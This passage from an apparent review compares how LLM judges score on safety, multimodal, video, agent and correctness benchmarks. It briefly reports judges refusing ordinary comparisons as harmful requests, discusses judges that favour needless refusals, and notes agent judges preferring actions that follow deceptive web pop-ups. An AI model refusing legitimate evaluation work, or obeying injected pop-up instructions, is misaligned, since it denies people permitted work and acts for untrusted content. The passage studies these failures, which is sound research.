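RMB also has a best-of-N version, in which the judge must rank the best answer above at least two others. A judge that guesses would succeed at most a third of the time.

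The next table combines scores from Lambert and colleagues, Malik and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Chen, Li and colleagues (2025). In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues ran RMB on a wider set of judges, including their own reasoning judges. All scores are percentages. The two RewardBench columns come from the lists of leading models in the original RewardBench and RewardBench 2 papers, and a dash marks a judge missing from the relevant list.

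| Judge | RewardBench, safety | RewardBench 2, safety | RMB, harmlessness pairs | RMB, harmlessness best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | – | – | 81.4 | 68.2 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | – | – | 80.9 | 68.2 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 88.2 | – | 79.5 | 67.4 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | – | 96.4 | 76.7 | 60.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | – | 76.4 | 51.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | – | 93.3 | 75.9 | 60.3 |
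| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | – | 94.2 | 72.1 | 56.1 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 81.2 | – | 69.3 | 54.3 |
| ArmoRM | 92.2 | – | 66.3 | 49.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | – | – | 66.1 | 29.9 |

Every judge in the table with scores on both kinds of test does worse on RMB, and their ranking changes. ArmoRM beats Eurus-RM-7B by 11 points on RewardBench safety but trails it by 3 on RMB's pairs. Choosing a safety judge by its RewardBench score could therefore mean picking one of the weaker judges for the kind of comparison RMB tests.

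Part of the drop comes from the labels. Zhou and colleagues asked three people to compare a sample of pairs from each test. People agreed with 89.1% of RewardBench's safety labels, but with only 78.0% of RMB's. A judge that matched people perfectly would therefore score about 78% on RMB. INF-ORM's 76.7% is close to that, so its 20-point fall from RewardBench 2 is weak evidence of poor judgement. GPT-4o scores slightly above 78%, perhaps because an OpenAI model produced the labels. ArmoRM's 66.3% is far enough below 78% to be a real shortfall.

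Some LLM judges also declined to choose, because their safety rules treated the comparison as a harmful request. RMB's scoring gives no credit for these refusals, which may partly explain why Gemini 1.5 Pro scored below a third in the best-of-N version, although it picked the better answer in 66.1% of pairs.

Accuracy also varied by subject. The leading judges did fairly well on non-violent crime and on specialised advice, such as medical or legal questions. Some exceeded 70% on sexual content, while others fell below chance. All of them were weak on privacy and intellectual property, where the harm is often harder to see in the answer's wording.

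Extended reasoning helps less with judging safety than with judging maths. Chen and colleagues trained two sets of judges, each in three sizes, one from ordinary chat models and the other from models that had already learned to reason at length. At the largest size, the judges built from reasoning models were much better at judging maths on another test (91.8% against 80.2%). On RMB's harmlessness pairs, the judges built from ordinary chat models scored higher at every size, with 80.9% against 77.1% for the largest.

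Judges that are better at helpfulness are generally better at harmlessness too, although the very best at each differ. Across all 19 judges in Zhou and colleagues' main table, the rank correlation between the two pairwise scores works out at about +0.69. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a judge can hardly excel at both, because the two rankings of the top ten judges had a correlation of −0.57. That seems too strong, because a judge can enter an overall top ten by being good at both or excellent at one, and leaving out the other judges tends to produce a negative correlation by itself.

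### When a safety dataset does not measure safety

PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, has separate labels for the more helpful answer and the safer one. On a harmful request, these may well differ, since detailed instructions are more helpful to the person who wants them.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) used 73,900 of these pairs to test a method for correcting a judge's biases. Accuracy rose from about 63% to 69%. The researchers counted the more helpful answer as correct, so neither figure measures safety. A judge that always preferred the safer answer would lose points whenever the other answer was labeled more helpful. Someone who saw only "PKU, 69%" in a list of results could easily conclude that the judge is bad at safety.

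### Whose policy the labels follow

Developers who want a judge to apply their own rules usually write them into its prompt. To test whether this works, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, 2026) gave 13 judges user requests to classify as safe or unsafe under a stated policy, then changed the policy. In one version, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content counted as unsafe. In another, every mention of a sensitive subject counted as unsafe, even a request for self-harm support services.

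On prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5%. Removing the original policy from the prompt had almost no effect on accuracy, which suggests that the judges were applying the rules from their training even when they were given a policy.

The judges could follow unusual rules in other circumstances. When the policy banned only ball sports, most judges classified everything correctly. When Alloula and colleagues kept the definitions but called the categories "1" and "2" and removed all mention of safety, the judges adapted more than twice as well. Misreading the policy therefore can't be the main problem. The experiment used single requests rather than pairs of answers, so the figures may not carry over exactly, but a judge with fixed ideas about safety will probably apply them in comparisons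 too.

If an ordinary test's labels agree with the judge's training, a high score doesn't show whether the judge followed the written policy.

### Writing a safety test that can be interpreted

The most useful change is to report each task separately. Suppose one judge is right on 95% of the pairs where refusing is better and 50% of the pairs where helping is better, while another is right on 80% of both. On RewardBench's mix of pairs, both would score about 80% overall, but the first would wrongly favour refusals in half of the harmless cases, and a chatbot trained on its verdicts could learn to refuse them. This bias is easy to see when the results also include scores for a judge that always favours refusing and one that always favours complying.

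The over-refusal pairs should resemble the harmful ones as closely as possible, like the earlier requests about a partner's messages and the user's own old phone, so that a judge has to attend to the request itself. A separate set of pairs in which neither answer refuses tests whether the judge can weigh degrees of harm. RMB's lower human agreement suggests that these labels need several annotators. *Who Judges the Judges?* keeps "disputed" as a third label beside "safe" and "unsafe", which is more honest than forcing a winner. Blocked requests and missing verdicts need a separate count, or the effects of a provider's filter will be mistaken for the judge's errors.

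Finally, the test should include the policy its labels follow, in enough detail that someone outside the project could relabel a pair and usually get the same result. If the judge is meant to follow that policy rather than its training, some pairs must have a different preferred response under each. For instance, a medical service might want to give its doctors plain answers about lethal drug doses, where a general chatbot would hold back. A judge that prefers the refusal in those pairs is not following the service's policy.

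## Comparisons that include images

When a prompt includes an image, a judge can also fail by misreading the image and then reasoning correctly from the mistake. The plainest claim that judges are weak on both reasoning and safety comes from a test with images, *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025). It had eight vision-language models (language models that accept images as well as text) judge 5,211 pairs and concluded that most of them struggle in both areas. The best judges were right 72% of the time overall, but the breakdown of results does not fit that conclusion neatly.

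### How Multimodal RewardBench makes its pairs

The Meta researchers covered six areas. For general requests, such as describing a photograph in detail or writing a fairy tale based on a painting, they picked two of six models at random to answer each prompt. Three annotators then decided whether each answer contained major errors or omissions, and which answer was better. Pairs with exactly one correct answer went into a set called general correctness, and the rest became preference pairs. The two sets share their prompt sources, models and annotators, and differ mainly in whether exactly one answer is correct.

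The knowledge pairs use exam questions from 30 college subjects, and the maths pairs use problems with diagrams or charts. As in JudgeBench, both answers in a pair come from the same model. Here the model answered each question ten times, and the researchers dropped the roughly 20% of prompts for which its answers were all correct or all incorrect. Subject experts, whom Meta paid $250 an hour, then read each solution that ended in the correct answer. They found flawed reasoning so often that the researchers removed 40% of the remaining samples.

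That failure rate is high, given that any automatic check of the final answer would have passed these solutions. Without expert review, a judge can lose points for identifying a real mistake. However, the experts did not read the rejected solutions or check the code.

The 582 coding pairs have existing labels. In about half, the task is to write the Python code that produces a chart, and in the rest it is to write the LaTeX (a typesetting language) that produces a pictured equation, table or algorithm. In the LaTeX pairs, the correct answer is the original source code and the incorrect one is a model's failed attempt, so a judge could use differences in style to tell them apart, as in RewardBench's maths pairs. Another 1,200 pairs each contain a right and a wrong answer to a short question about a picture.

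Each judge saw each pair once, in random order, so the chance level is 50%.

### Which scores are low

The table gives accuracy in percent for five of the eight judges.

| Judge | Preference | General correctness | Knowledge | Maths | Coding | Bias | Toxicity | Short visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.8 | 62.6 | 73.9 | 68.6 | 65.1 | 76.8 | 60.6 | 85.6 |
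| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.7 | 63.5 | 66.3 | 68.9 | 55.5 | 94.5 | 58.2 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o | 69.0 | 62.6 | 72.0 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 74.8 | 58.8 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 68.4 | 60.0 | 61.2 | 56.3 | 53.1 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 77.1 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 65.8 | 57.8 | 55.5 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 20.9 | 50.4 | 55.8 |

GPT-4o scored well below its 69.0% on preference in both coding and toxicity, which fits the claim that judges fall short on reasoning and safety. Its maths score is only 1.4 points below its preference score, which could easily be chance, and its knowledge score is higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both scored about a point higher on maths than on preference. But the two Llama models scored 12 and 15 points lower on maths, and the smaller one's maths score is at the level of guessing.

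The safety results are just as mixed. All five judges scored at least seven points lower on toxicity than on preference, but the top three scored higher on bias than on preference. Weighting the toxicity and bias parts by size gives overall safety scores of 69% for Claude and 76% for Gemini, both above their preference scores.

The weakness also extends beyond reasoning and safety. GPT-4o scored only 62.6% on general correctness, where the prompts are captions and everyday requests. In one pair, a car waits at a traffic light under a sign with three arrows, the user asks how many directions it could go, and the rejected answer is two. All eight judges scored lower on general correctness than on general preference. The two sets are otherwise very similar, so this is better evidence of a correctness gap than the maths and coding scores are. Part of the shortfall may come from the labels, since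 all three annotators agreed about correctness only 75% of the time and a two-to-one vote was enough to decide a label.

### What the safety pairs ask

Neither safety part contains a harmful request or a refusal, so the scores have little in common with those from text-only safety tests. In the toxicity part, the prompt shows a meme and asks whether it is mean, and the two answers are "yes" and "no", so the judge is in effect classifying the meme. On 500 such pairs, guessing would usually produce a score between 46% and 54%. Both Llama models fall in that range, and the best judge is only about six points above it. Some labels may also fit the question badly, because they come from the Hateful Memes dataset and a meme can be mean without being hateful.

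In the bias part, the prompt pairs a photograph of a person with a question such as whether the person is rich or poor, what job they have, or whether they have links to crime. The preferred answer is "unclear", because these things cannot be determined from appearance, and the rejected answer is a definite guess.

Llama 3.2 11B scored 20.9% here, which means it chose the definite answer in about 402 of 508 pairs. Random guessing would have chosen it about 254 times. The order of the answers was random, so position bias can't explain the difference. The model could evidently tell the two answers apart but usually preferred the wrong kind, so reversing its verdicts would give 79% accuracy.

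The judging prompt could explain the low score, so the score doesn't prove that the model treats wealth as visible in a face. The prompt, which is almost the same as the MT-Bench one, tells the judge to choose the assistant that "answers the user's question better", and a judge could take "unclear" as a failure to answer. Yasunaga and colleagues suggest that models may do worse than chance on such tasks until they are large enough to overcome the tendency. The 90B model's score of 52.0% is consistent with that suggestion, but also with guessing.

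High scores on the bias part are hard to interpret too. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to rank real image captions above altered ones, with no safety examples. One built on a 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% on bias, and one built the same way on an 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%. The researchers attribute both results to answer length, since the smaller model tended to give longer answers lower scores and the larger model tended to give them higher scores. No question in the bias part calls for a definite answer, so a judge that always preferred "unclear" would get full marks, as with refusals in RewardBench 2.

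### Newer judges on the same test

Newer results use the public version of the test, which is smaller, at 4,711 pairs. Its safety score covers only bias because the licence for Hateful Memes kept Meta from publishing the toxicity pairs. Li and colleagues recalculated GPT-4o's overall accuracy without the memes, and it rose from 71.5% to 72.8% even though the judge had not changed.

*MSRL* (2026), a paper on training multimodal judges, reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.7% on safety, 94.2% on knowledge and 93.0% on short visual questions. The paper's safety figure for GPT-4o is 74.8%, the same as the original bias score, which confirms that the memes are missing. On general requests and reasoning combined, Gemini 3 Pro scored 82.4%, far above GPT-4o's 65.4%, but the combined figure can't show whether reasoning still lags behind preference.

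The same paper reports that GPT-5-mini scored 76.8% on knowledge but only 50.4% on safety and 51.2% on short visual questions, where the older GPT-4o scored 36 points higher. Answers in both weak areas are very short, so the low scores may come from how the model handled that format rather than poor judgement about bias.

The safety part of another test, MM-RLHF-RewardBench, is probably too small to support firm conclusions. The scores reported for it in *DT2IT-MRM* (2026) are all multiples of 1/32, which suggests it has about 32 pairs. GPT-5.2's 59.4% would then be 19 correct verdicts, which guessing could easily produce, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 87.5% would be 28. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) introduces a set of 240 image prompts, 80 on safety and 80 on visual reasoning. People ranked eight answers to each, which gives 28 possible pairs per prompt.

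### Answers that contain images

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) covers models that produce images as well as read them. It has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks and doesn't test safety. Three tasks involve generating or editing images, and their labels record which result people preferred. The fourth is reasoning about images. Its preferred answers must be correct, and all three annotators must have found the reasoning sound. The rejected answers are either wrong or reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

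Every judge saw each pair in both orders, and each verdict counted separately, so guessing earns 50%. Accuracy is again in percent.

| Judge | Text to image | Image editing | Mixed text and images | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 |
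| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 |

GPT-4o scores about ten points lower on reasoning than on the average generation task. The gap is under three points for GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro does better on reasoning than on anything else. Gemini's lead on reasoning over generation is probably a little exaggerated, because Hu and colleagues removed the easy generation pairs, on which nearly all of a panel of nine judges agreed, and this lowered the generation scores. They did not filter the reasoning pairs this way.

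Much of the trouble with reasoning comes from judges strongly favouring answers that include sketches or marked-up images. GPT-4o picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when that answer had images and the worse one was plain text, but less than 19% of the time when the reverse was true. Averaged together, these results look like guessing, but they reflect a consistent preference for images, whichever answer is better. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 88.2% to 38.9% in the same comparison, and even Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 17.9 points.

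### Video

*VideoRewardBench* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 judges on 1,563 pairs about videos. The long-description pairs are the closest to ordinary preference, and their labels come from a majority vote of three annotators. In the short-question pairs, the judge chooses between a right and a wrong option. Each reasoning pair contains two worked solutions from one model, and the researchers dropped the pair if any annotator found a critical flaw in the solution with the right answer.

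The safety pairs are entirely different from Meta's. The written request is harmless by itself and becomes harmful only when combined with the video. For example, someone might ask how to make the object in a clip that shows a home-made weapon. One answer complies with the request and the other does not, and the researchers matched their lengths.

| Judge | Long descriptions | Short questions | Reasoning | Safety |
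|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 62.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.0 | 48.4 | 58.3 | 82.9 |
| GPT-4o | 63.3 | 50.8 | 57.9 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 68.9 | 48.4 | 52.5 | 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.2 | 37.5 | 46.8 | 80.1 |

All five judges do worse on reasoning than on long descriptions, though Gemini's difference could be due to chance. Safety results are less consistent. Claude does far better on safety than on long descriptions, and the small Qwen model beats the large one by 35 points on safety, though it scores lower in every other category.

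A good bias score on Multimodal RewardBench doesn't predict a good score on video safety. *MSRL* reports that the reward model MM-RLHF-Reward scored 92.9% on bias and 65.2% on video safety, while the LLM judge LLaVA-Critic-7B scored 70.7% and 77.5%.

*Video Understanding Reward Modeling* (2026) criticises VideoRewardBench for short answers without written reasoning, and for showing each pair only once, which leaves it open to position bias. The first criticism is overstated, because the knowledge and reasoning pairs include written reasoning, and the 413 pairs with one-word or multiple-choice answers lower the average length. The second is fair, because a strongly biased judge's accuracy still moves towards 50% when the order is random.

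### Agents

*Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well judges compare single steps by agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating a website or controlling a robot. Its 1,136 pairs cover perception, planning and safety. Each judge sees the two steps in both orders, and its score is the average over the two orders. GPT-4o scored 65.9% on perception, 73.2% on planning and 39.2% on safety.

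The safety score combines two different tasks. In 82 pairs, a household robot receives a risky instruction, such as putting a fork in the microwave. The better plan includes a warning, and the worse one just follows the instruction. GPT-4o scored 61.0% on these. The other 100 pairs show a web page with a deceptive pop-up, and one of the two proposed actions complies with it. GPT-4o was right 17.5% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 15.0%, so both usually preferred the unsafe action. The judge sees the same screenshot as the agent, so the pop-up may have misled the judge too.

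Men and colleagues conclude that stronger models are not necessarily better safety judges. The small model Phi-3.5-vision had the highest safety score, 51.9%, and scored 52.8% on perception and 47.8% on planning. It was probably guessing throughout, and it came first on safety because the others were systematically wrong. The researchers added to this effect by favouring pairs that three small models found moderately or very difficult. All the judges date from 2024, so the results may not apply to current ones.

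### Errors of seeing and errors of reasoning

The short visual questions are the best test of visual perception alone, because their answers contain no argument to follow. GPT-4o scored 87.2% on them in Multimodal RewardBench, so it could usually read a picture well enough to answer one simple question. Its general correctness score was much lower, possibly because checking a long caption requires many such readings.

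Video is harder. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 55.9% on VideoRewardBench's short questions, 11 points below its reasoning score. Zhang and colleagues removed every short question that an older model, Qwen2-VL-7B, answered correctly. That model's successor scored 37.5%, probably because of this selection, since a judge that misreads videos in the same way as the older model will tend to choose the wrong option.

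A judge should miss less of a video when it is shown more frames. LLaVA-Critic-72B's overall accuracy rose from 52.0% with one frame to 63.0% with 64. But Qwen2.5-VL-72B's accuracy on safety fell by 6% between two frames and 64, so missing what was on screen can't be the only reason for its poor safety score.

VL-RewardBench, an older image test, separates hallucinations (claims about things that aren't in the picture) from reasoning errors. In the *MSRL* results, Gemini 3 Pro scored 78.9% on hallucinations and 86.7% on reasoning, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.7% and 60.8%. Gemini 3 Pro, the newer judge, seems to be worse at checking what is in the picture than at reasoning.

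Multimodal RewardBench 2 includes pairs in which both final answers are right but one response has flawed reasoning, so a judge can't pick the better response just by working out the answer. When both responses were plain text, GPT-5 scored 75.9% on these pairs and 80.3% on pairs where one final answer was wrong. It could evidently follow much of the reasoning as well as check the final answer.

Training results suggest that some of a judge's mistakes about images have little to do with how it processes them. The judge in *MSRL* first trained on 400,000 text-only comparisons, while the part of the model that processes images was frozen. Without this stage, its accuracy fell from 78.2% to 73.4% on hallucinations and from 74.2% to 70.2% on reasoning. The comparison is slightly confounded because the researchers also left out some introductory training on written explanations.

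None of these tests completely separates errors in reading the image from errors in reasoning, because the judge must interpret a picture before reasoning about it. A better test would show the judge each pair twice, once with the image and once with an accurate written description in its place. Errors that disappeared with the description would be errors in reading the image.

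## Comparing judges on preference and on correctness

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that GPT-4o agreed with people on 83.2% of MT-Bench's preference pairs but picked the correct answer in only 66.7% of JudgeBench's pairs. Two scores from one judge can't show whether GPT-4o is worse at judging correctness than preference or JudgeBench is just the harder test. JudgeBench may be harder because the two answers in each pair are always close in quality, while MT-Bench often pairs a strong chatbot's answer with a weak one's.

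A second judge makes it easier to tell. In the same study, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.9% on MT-Bench and 96.4% on JudgeBench. Both judges saw the same pairs, so the difficulty of the tests can't explain why one fell by 16.5 points and the other rose by 11.5. Most of that 28-point difference must come from the judges. (Some of it may come from GPT-4o's handicap on JudgeBench, where it wrote all the answers.)

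It also helps to know what a perfect judge would score. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists, then computed a standard reliability statistic from its verdicts. The result was 0.522, which looks mediocre, but the correct labels gave 0.523, so a perfect judge would have looked just as mediocre. In simulations, Zhu kept the judge's error rate at 4.7% and changed only how much the answers varied in quality. The statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

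A perfect judge scores 100% on correctness pairs as long as the labels are right, but it scores lower on preference pairs because the people who labeled them disagree with one another.

### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between a judge and the labels after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement, and $p_e$ is the share expected if the judge gave each verdict as often as it does now but independently of the labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

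Suppose the first answer is better in half of the pairs, and the judge picks the first answer half of the time. Chance agreement is then $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. A judge that agrees with 85% of the labels has a kappa of

$$\frac{0.85 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.70$$

Kappa can also be misleading. RewardBench's data lists the better answer first in every pair, so a judge that picks the first answer 95% of the time is right 95% of the time. Its kappa is still zero, because picking the first answer at random 95% of the time would be just as accurate. Norman and colleagues predicted kappas of at most 0.05 on RewardBench for this reason. When they put the answers in random order, the kappas ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

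MT-Bench has a third label, the tie. Norman and colleagues report that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48, and they attribute the drop to balanced labels, which they say raise chance agreement. Balanced labels don't explain a kappa that low, because with three equally common labels, chance agreement is one third and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78.

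The two figures appear to cover different comparisons. The 85% leaves out pairs that the human voter called a tie, while kappa includes them. When Zheng and colleagues counted ties in the original MT-Bench study, GPT-4's agreement with people fell from 85% to 66%, which gives

$$\frac{0.66 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.49$$

Ties account for nearly all of the drop. With ties counted, people agreed with each other 63% of the time on the first part of the questions and 67% on the second, which gives kappas of about 0.45 and 0.51. A judge with a kappa of 0.48 on MT-Bench therefore agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other.

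The same kappa can occur with quite different levels of raw agreement. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared two small OpenAI judges on 29 tasks. The judges agreed on 76% of the tasks, with a kappa of 0.51.

### Twenty-one judges on three tests

Norman and colleagues tested 21 LLM judges from nine companies in March and April 2026, on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 350 from JudgeBench and 2,981 from RewardBench. They measured accuracy in runs that showed each pair once. In other runs, the judges saw pairs in both orders, and 17 judges also evaluated the same pairs three to five times. The study covers about 541,000 judgements.

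The table gives accuracy in percent for eight of the judges. The MT-Bench figures leave out human ties.

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | Difference | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1 | 66.4 | −17.7 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 66.7 | −16.5 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6 | 81.2 | −2.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2 | 83.1 | −0.1 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
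| Kimi K2.5 | 84.6 | 86.4 | +1.8 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.1 | 92.0 | +6.9 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8 | 95.6 | +10.8 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 96.4 | +11.5 | 0.51 | 0.84 |

Seven of the 21 judges scored higher on correctness than on preference. Four are in the table, and the other three are Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-oss 120B and MiniMax M2.7. With only 350 JudgeBench pairs, a difference of two or three points could easily be chance. The higher score on correctness is clear for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the two Claude models at the bottom of the table, borderline for MiniMax, and uncertain for the rest.

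Measured by kappa, 15 of the 21 judges, including GPT-5.4, did better on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. But kappa counts the ties on MT-Bench, where people often disagree, and this makes the preference scores look worse. Accuracy is therefore the more cautious basis for claiming a reversal.

Gemini's 96.4% accuracy is probably a little too high. With two balanced labels, it would give a kappa of about 0.93, but the reported kappa is 0.84. This gap could arise if about 5% of the pairs had no usable verdict and the accuracy figure excluded them. Counting those pairs as errors would lower Gemini's accuracy to about 92%, still well above its MT-Bench score. The same correction would put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 94%, which is consistent with its higher kappa.

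The judges' consistency, which can be measured without labels, supports the reversal. When the answers swapped places, most judges changed their verdicts more often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, with average rates of 17.3% and 9.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 instead changed theirs less often on JudgeBench (2.0% and 2.2%) than on MT-Bench (3.5% and 3.8%). The correctness pairs seem easier for these two judges to decide.

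Norman and colleagues switched off or sharply limited extended reasoning in most of the models that offer it, so GPT-5.4's 81.2% may understate what it can do. Their list of settings shows no such restriction for GPT-oss 120B or MiniMax M2.7, which may partly explain why both ranked much higher on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench.

### Why preference scores stay near 85%

GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons in 2023, and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 84.9% in 2026. Judges improved greatly in those three years, but agreement on MT-Bench has little room to rise.

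The limit follows from how often people agree with each other, which is about 81% with ties left out. Imagine a perfect judge that always picks the answer most people prefer. Its agreement with a single voter depends on how the disagreement is spread across the pairs. If every pair divides people equally, 81% agreement means that about 89% of voters choose the more popular answer each time:

$$0.89^2 + 0.11^2 \approx 0.81$$

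The perfect judge would then score 89%. At the other extreme, if people all agreed on 62% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 38%, the perfect judge would be right on all of the first group and half of the second, or 81%. The ceiling is therefore between 81% and 89%, and the 21 judges scored between 78.8% and 85.1%.

People can also contradict themselves. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, human evaluators on complex tasks gave inconsistent verdicts for about a third of the pairs when they saw the same two responses in the opposite order.

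The strongest judges are close to the limit set by the MT-Bench labels, and JudgeBench has no similar limit, so the reversal doesn't mean that they are bad at judging preference. A judge can also score nearly the same on both benchmarks and still be weak at judging correctness. GPT-5.4 scored only 2.4 points lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, but it was wrong about which answer was correct in almost one in five JudgeBench pairs.

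### Why the rankings change

The 21 judges' kappas span a range of 0.135 on MT-Bench, 0.28 on RewardBench and 0.60 on JudgeBench, where a kappa of 1 is perfect agreement. The wider range makes progress much easier to see on JudgeBench. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61 on JudgeBench, but was 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench.

Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. These changes look large partly because the MT-Bench scores are close together. The judges in 5th and 15th place on MT-Bench differ by only 0.03 in kappa, so Llama's 5th place was not strong evidence that it was a good judge.

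The judges' published ranks on JudgeBench correlate at about 0.89 with their ranks on RewardBench and about 0.50 with their ranks on MT-Bench. RewardBench would therefore be a much better guide than MT-Bench for choosing a judge of correctness, even though it is older than JudgeBench and easier for most of these judges.

The study contains several small errors, none of which affects the main result. The abstract gives the largest change in rank as 14 places, but the results section gives 15. One passage ranks Llama 19th on JudgeBench and another ranks it 20th, which matches its published kappa. Norman and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4.6 is in the top three on every test, but their table ranks it fourth on RewardBench. They also write that JudgeBench includes creative writing, but it does not.

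### An earlier test of both abilities

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) had already tested judges on both preference and correctness in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The preference part of their test, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. The answers come from 20 popular models, and 6,120 people voted on them.

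For the correctness part, four models each answered questions from five existing tests, 32 times per question, and a program checked the answers. Frick and colleagues generally dropped questions that a model got right less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. They then drew five pairs for each remaining question, each with one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. Random guessing would score 50% in both parts.

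The table gives accuracy in percent. The correctness average covers all five subjects.

| Judge | Human preference | Correctness average | Maths | General knowledge | Graduate science | Coding | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.3 | 68 | 86 | 81 | 63 | 54 | 58 |
| Athene-RM-70B (reward model) | 66.6 | 69 | 79 | 77 | 59 | 68 | 62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.5 | 63 | 81 | 71 | 57 | 54 | 56 |
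| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.3 | 63 | 73 | 73 | 56 | 58 | 56 |

Even in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about the same on preference and correctness on average, though its accuracy ranged from 86% in maths to 54% in coding. A small reward model, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, got 74% of the coding pairs right, so Claude's low coding score reflects a weakness in the judge rather than impossible pairs.

The preference scores are also far below the 85% typical of MT-Bench. PPE mostly compares strong models with each other, so its answers are probably closer in quality and people have less reason to agree. Much of the apparent gap between preference and correctness scores in 2024 may have come from comparing MT-Bench's easy pairs with JudgeBench's hard ones.

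Frick and colleagues also tested whether accuracy on human preference or accuracy on correctness better predicts how useful a reward model is in training. They used nine reward models to train nine versions of the same small chatbot, then collected 12,190 votes on the results. Accuracy on human preference better predicted the chatbots' ranking, which is unsurprising because people's votes also determined that ranking. The experiment doesn't show which measure to use when the aim is a chatbot that gives correct answers.

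### The reversal in a second study

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested another set of 21 judges on pairs from 17 datasets. They mainly study how judges weigh the different qualities of an answer, but they also report each judge's accuracy on every dataset. These figures let us check whether the reversal also appears with newer judges and other preference labels.

Two of the datasets come from PPE. Another, Arena-Expert, consists of human votes collected by LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena. The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent before Cao and colleagues adjusted them to fit each dataset.

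| Judge | JudgeBench (correctness) | Arena-Expert (preference) | PPE (correctness) | PPE (preference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 93.5 | 59.0 | 80.9 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.9 | 63.3 | 78.6 | 66.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.3 | 66.4 | 79.6 | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.4 | 61.9 | 63.0 | 66.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.9 | 59.0 | 62.8 | 66.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.9 | 63.0 | 56.8 | 66.9 |
| Average of all 21 | 73.2 | 59.6 | 66.6 | 63.8 |

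Of the 21 judges, 19 scored higher on JudgeBench than on Arena-Expert, including Kimi K3, which scored 34.5 points higher. Arena-Expert is evidently a hard test of preference, since no judge scored above 66.4% on it. Even judges that are mediocre at correctness, such as Llama 4 Maverick with 66.9% on JudgeBench, therefore show a reversed gap, scoring higher on correctness than on preference.

The two PPE columns make a fairer comparison because the preference scores are less compressed. Of the 21 judges, 12 scored higher on correctness and 9 on preference. Gemma 3 27B scored ten points lower on correctness than on preference, while the newer Gemma 4 31B scored eleven points higher. From the older model to the newer, preference accuracy rose by only 2 points and correctness accuracy by 23.

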